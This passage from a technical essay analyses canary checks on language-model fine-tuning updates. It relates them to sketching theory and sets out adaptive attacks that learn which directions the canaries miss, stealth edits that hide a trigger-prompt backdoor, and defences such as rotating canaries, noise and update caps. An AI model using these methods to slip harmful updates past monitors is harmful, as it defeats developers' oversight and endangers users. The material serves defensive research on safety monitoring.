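Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem for more than a decade. A linear sketch compresses a list of n numbers into k weighted sums, where k is usually much smaller than n. Systems that monitor network traffic or sales use sketches because the full list would take too much memory. First-order canary readings have the same form. If the canary gradients are the rows of a matrix A, the readings are the k numbers in AΔ.

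The best-studied task is estimating the length of the list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) introduces the problem with a one-row sketch, which multiplies each entry by a random sign, 1 or −1, and adds up the results. The square of this sum equals the list's squared length on average over the random signs.

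Suppose the list has 100 entries, each 1 or −1, so its squared length is 100. The estimate is 10,000 if the list matches the random signs exactly, and 0 if it matches half of them. Adding rows makes such errors rare for inputs chosen without knowledge of the signs, and the number of these inputs that a good random sketch can handle grows exponentially with k. But if someone uses earlier answers to choose later inputs, those inputs depend on the signs, and the guarantee no longer applies.

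### How many answers give a sketch away

*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2018; first presented in 2013) proved that no linear sketch can avoid this problem, even for a task easier than estimating a length. The sketch has to answer 0 if the length is at most 1 and 1 if it is at least B, where B is at least 2. Either answer is correct for lengths in between.

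For any sketch with k rows, an attacker who sees only these yes-or-no answers can, with high probability, find a distribution of inputs on which the sketch fails a constant fraction of the time. The attack uses a number of queries polynomial in k and B and takes at most k rounds. Queries within a round don't depend on each other's answers. The theorem holds even if the sketch has unlimited computing power and nearly as many rows as the input has entries.

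Accurate answers gradually reveal the row space, the set of directions that the sketch can measure. An attacker who knew the row space could submit either a list of zeros or a list of large magnitude at right angles to every row. Both give readings of zero, so no rule based on the readings can tell them apart. In the canary setting, the second list is a large update with no predicted effect on any canary.

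That theorem allows inputs with unlimited precision, whereas computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that sketches whose entries are whole numbers of limited size can also be attacked. An attacker who submits only whole numbers can make such a sketch fail after a number of queries that is polynomial in k and log n. The result holds for almost any number of rows below n, and in the paper's outline of the attack the sketch again returns only 0 or 1. This case needed its own proof because limited precision could have helped the defender, since one weighted sum can encode several limited-precision numbers. For example, if three input entries are whole numbers from 0 to 9, x₁ + 10x₂ + 100x₃ reveals all three.

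Polynomial could still mean an impractically large number. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, reduced it to about k². If the task requires telling apart two lengths that differ by a relative amount of order α, their attack needs at most on the order of

k + α²k² log(2 + α²k)

queries. With probability at least 0.9, it ends with a run of consecutive queries in which close to half of the answers are wrong. Tossing a coin would also get about half of them wrong.

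The defender, who answers the queries, fails despite having nearly every advantage. It knows the matrix A, the attack, the full history of the interaction and the distribution of the next input. It also has unlimited computing power and may change its rule after every query. But it sees the input itself only through the k readings. The formula also shows that more precise answers reveal more to the attacker. With α around 1/√k, which is about 3% for 1,000 rows, a number of queries proportional to k is enough for the attack to succeed.

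Woodruff and Zhou prove a lower limit on the number of queries needed to attack a Gaussian sketch, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. Any attack that reliably makes the sketch's length estimate wrong by more than a factor of two needs at least on the order of k adaptive queries, even if the attacker sees every reading in full. With each query, the attacker learns how the sketch acts on one direction. Directions perpendicular to all the earlier queries remain as unpredictable as they were at the start, so the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to k to predict the random matrix well enough to exploit it. On the order of k queries is also enough if the sketch reports its estimated length as a number.

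Up to constant and logarithmic factors, 16 canaries correspond to between 16 and 256 queries, and 1,000 canaries correspond to between 1,000 and 1 million.

### How well the theorems fit canary checks

Those figures don't estimate how many fine-tuning jobs an attacker would need. Most of the theorems concern the length of the input, but a developer has the whole update and can compute its length exactly without canaries, or run further tests on it. The theorems also assume answers that are mostly accurate about length, while a canary check accepts or rejects updates based on predicted harm. An attacker would learn nothing about the canaries from a check that rejected every update.

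The problem extends beyond length estimation. In *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied a popular sketch that identifies the largest entries in a list. Its standard version fails after a number of queries proportional to its number of rows, even when it reports only which entries are large, not their values. In their simulations, about five queries per row built up a bias as large as the sketch's ordinary noise. Only the final query depended on earlier answers. They conclude that someone could construct a harmful input after watching the system operate normally.

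A second difference is that the attackers in these theorems can submit any list of numbers. A fine-tuning customer chooses text, may never see the resulting weight changes, and must deal with the randomness of training. This probably makes the canaries harder to learn, but nobody has shown by how much. None of the detection experiments described earlier included an adaptive attacker. Someone who uploads finished adapters for approval is much more like the attacker in the theorems.

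The sketch in the theorems is also fixed, whereas canary gradients change whenever the developer accepts an update. Test-time training that discards its updates matches the theorems more closely because its canary gradients stay fixed.

The lower limit on queries is even less reassuring for canaries, because it depends on the rows being random and canary gradients come from recognisable kinds of text. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that the leading directions of one refusal's gradient overlapped strongly with those of a whole batch, so an attacker with the model's weights may be able to guess part of the covered space without submitting anything. Choosing canaries by a known method could make guessing easier, just as using a known method made auditors' test images easier to recognise.

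A canary set becomes less secret as the developer uses it. If an attacker has been watching, a passed check after 10,000 visible decisions is weaker evidence that an update is harmless than a passed check on the first day.

### Edits that almost no test prompt activates

Some attackers don't need to learn anything about the canaries. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who edits a model's weights directly so that it gives a chosen response to one trigger prompt. The edited model contains a detector that reacts only when a prompt's features (the vector that represents it at one layer) are close to the trigger's, and a threshold θ controls how close they must be. A dishonest employee or a redistributor of an open-weight model could make this kind of edit, but a customer who can only upload training text could not make it directly.

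Sutton and colleagues prove a limit on how often a test prompt will activate the edit. Suppose the attacker draws the trigger at random from some distribution, for example by adding random typos to a sentence. For any test prompt chosen without knowledge of the trigger,

P(the prompt activates the edit) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2)

where n is the intrinsic dimension of the possible triggers' features. This measures how spread out a cloud of vectors is, which can be much less than the number of coordinates suggests. To define it, draw two vectors x and y independently from the cloud and let

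n = −1 − log₂ P((x − y)·y ≥ δ)

With δ = 0, the condition means that x extends at least as far as y in y's direction. This is common in a narrow cloud of points and rare in one that spreads in many directions. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, n equals d. If every point is the same and δ is negative, n is −1 and the upper limit on the probability is 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem uses δ = 2θ(θ − 2), which is about −0.02 for the threshold in the paper's experiments.

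Every two extra dimensions halve the limit. If n is 20, a given test prompt activates the edit with probability at most about 1 in 1,450. Adding up the probabilities for 1,000 canaries shows that the chance of any of them activating the edit is at most 69%, which is a weak guarantee for the attacker. If n is 40, the limit is about 1 in 1.5 million for one prompt and 0.07% for 1,000 canaries. The developer would then need at least 740,000 prompts for an even chance that one of them activates the edit.

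In a companion theorem, the trigger is fixed and the test prompts are random. The same formula applies, but with the intrinsic dimension of the test prompts' features. Sampling varied canaries doesn't solve the problem, because more varied prompts can make the limit even smaller.

In tests on three language models, edits in the middle and later layers activated on almost none of the other prompts in the dataset. Sutton and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension was typically much lower than the number of coordinates and peaked about halfway through the model, where edits also worked best.

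This problem differs from a missing first-order reading because a canary that doesn't activate the edit behaves almost as before, apart from a small effect when the edit overwrites an existing neuron. A measured check would therefore pass too. A first-order check might raise an alarm by accident, because a linear prediction doesn't account for a detector that stays off for nearly every prompt. The edits in the experiments multiplied the detector's signal by 10,000, which suggests unusually large changes to a few weights. A limit on the change to any single weight might catch such edits, regardless of the canary results.

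### Replacing the canaries

The most direct defense against an attacker who watches the decisions is to keep the canaries secret and replace them before the decisions reveal too much. Using a new sketch for every query removes the dependence on earlier answers, but it uses up the canaries quickly. If a developer divides 1,000 canaries into groups of ten and uses each group once, the canaries last for 100 decisions, and each decision covers at most ten directions instead of 1,000.

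Each group of canaries lasts longer if the provider announces its decisions in batches. Cohen and Stemmer point out that a suitable random sketch keeps its ordinary guarantee for all the queries in a round if each round uses fresh rows. Similarly, a provider could announce its decisions once a week and change canaries at the same time. An attacker could then respond to what the decisions revealed only once a week, but honest customers would also have to wait for their models.

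The developer can write new canaries too. Each one needs a target answer and a gradient, and the new set needs its own alarm threshold. If the developer saved the harmless updates from the previous calibration, they can reuse them, so the extra work is mostly computing the new readings. If they also saved copies of the updates they accepted, they can test those again with the new canaries. Hardt and Woodruff note that many sketching systems can't switch to a new matrix this way because they no longer have the original input.

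Replacing the canaries helps only if the new ones are hard to predict from the old ones. If every set consists of short refusals with nearly the same gradients, an attacker who has learned one set can largely predict the next. More varied canaries would be harder to predict, but the developer would need good target answers for a wider range of behaviour.

### Revealing less with each decision

Returning only "accepted" or "rejected" is sensible, since numerical readings reveal more, but the theorems show that yes-or-no answers can be enough for an attacker to find directions the probes miss. Keeping the decision itself secret is difficult, because if the provider silently discards an update, the customer can usually tell that the model hasn't learned anything.

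Adding noise to the answers gives more protection. The usual method comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a published result. Here, the records are the random parts of the sketch. Cohen and colleagues designed a noisy version of their sketch that stays accurate for a number of queries proportional to the square of its size, and similar methods exist for estimating lengths. With 1,000 rows, this could mean on the order of a million queries instead of a thousand.

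Cohen and Stemmer prove that no rule for answering from the same fixed sketch can do much better than this. The closest a developer can come to changing the rule is to keep the same canaries and adjust the threshold after each suspected attack. The theorem gives reason to doubt that such adjustments can replace new canaries.

Noise also makes the check less accurate. Suppose the threshold for a rise in canary loss is 0.010, and the developer adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.004. An update with a true rise of 0.006 will fail 16% of the time, and one with a true rise of 0.014 will pass 16% of the time. If someone resubmits an update, the developer should reuse the same noise, because otherwise a harmful update could pass on a later attempt.

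Limiting the number of submissions is simpler. At ten jobs a day, a thousand decisions take 100 days and a million take about 270 years. An attacker with many accounts could go much faster, so accounts that might be working together have to share one limit. The limit also slows honest customers who need to run many experiments.

### Smaller updates and fewer trainable weights

A cap on the length of each update works even if the attacker knows every canary. Reducing the cap to a tenth reduces the uncovered term in the coverage bound to a tenth and the curvature term to a hundredth. But the cap also restricts useful learning. Because small updates add up, the developer also needs to cap the total distance from a trusted version, and legitimate updates will gradually use up that allowance.

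Length is also an imperfect measure of risk. In the earlier pair of two-weight models, the same change to the second weight affects one model's output ten times as much as the other's, so a cap that is safe for one model may be far too loose for another.

Assuming that an attacker will stop early has worked badly in a related field, the protection of released models against harmful fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences and found that each assumed a limited attacker. It tested six of them by continuing the training, which left the model more harmful than at release in all 72 defended runs.

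Restricting which weights can change reduces the number of uncovered dimensions. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains two smaller matrices with 8 × 4,096 entries each. That makes 65,536 trainable numbers, each one a dimension, compared with almost 17 million in the full matrix. But 1,000 canaries still leave at least 64,536 of those dimensions uncovered, and putting an adapter of the same size on each of 64 matrices raises the total to more than four million.

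This is still enough for the attack in Cohen and Stemmer's theorem, which needs only 40k + 1 coordinates for k canaries, or 40,001 for 1,000 canaries. The comparison assumes that the developer takes the canary gradients with respect to the adapter's parameters and that the attacker can choose those parameters freely. A rank-4 adapter on the same matrix has 32,768 parameters, too few for that theorem, but Hardt and Woodruff's older theorem applies even when the input has only slightly more entries than the sketch has rows.

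The canary readings can fully determine an update only if there are at least as many independent canaries as trainable numbers. To meet this condition with 1,000 canaries, a developer would have to let customers train at most 1,000 numbers, which would rule out most ordinary fine-tuning. Covering the rank-8 adapter would take 65,536 canaries with independent gradients. Those gradients would fit in about 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number, but finding that many useful prompts would be much harder than storing the gradients. Even with every direction covered, the developer would still have to decide which changes in the readings were harmful, because every useful update would also change at least one reading.
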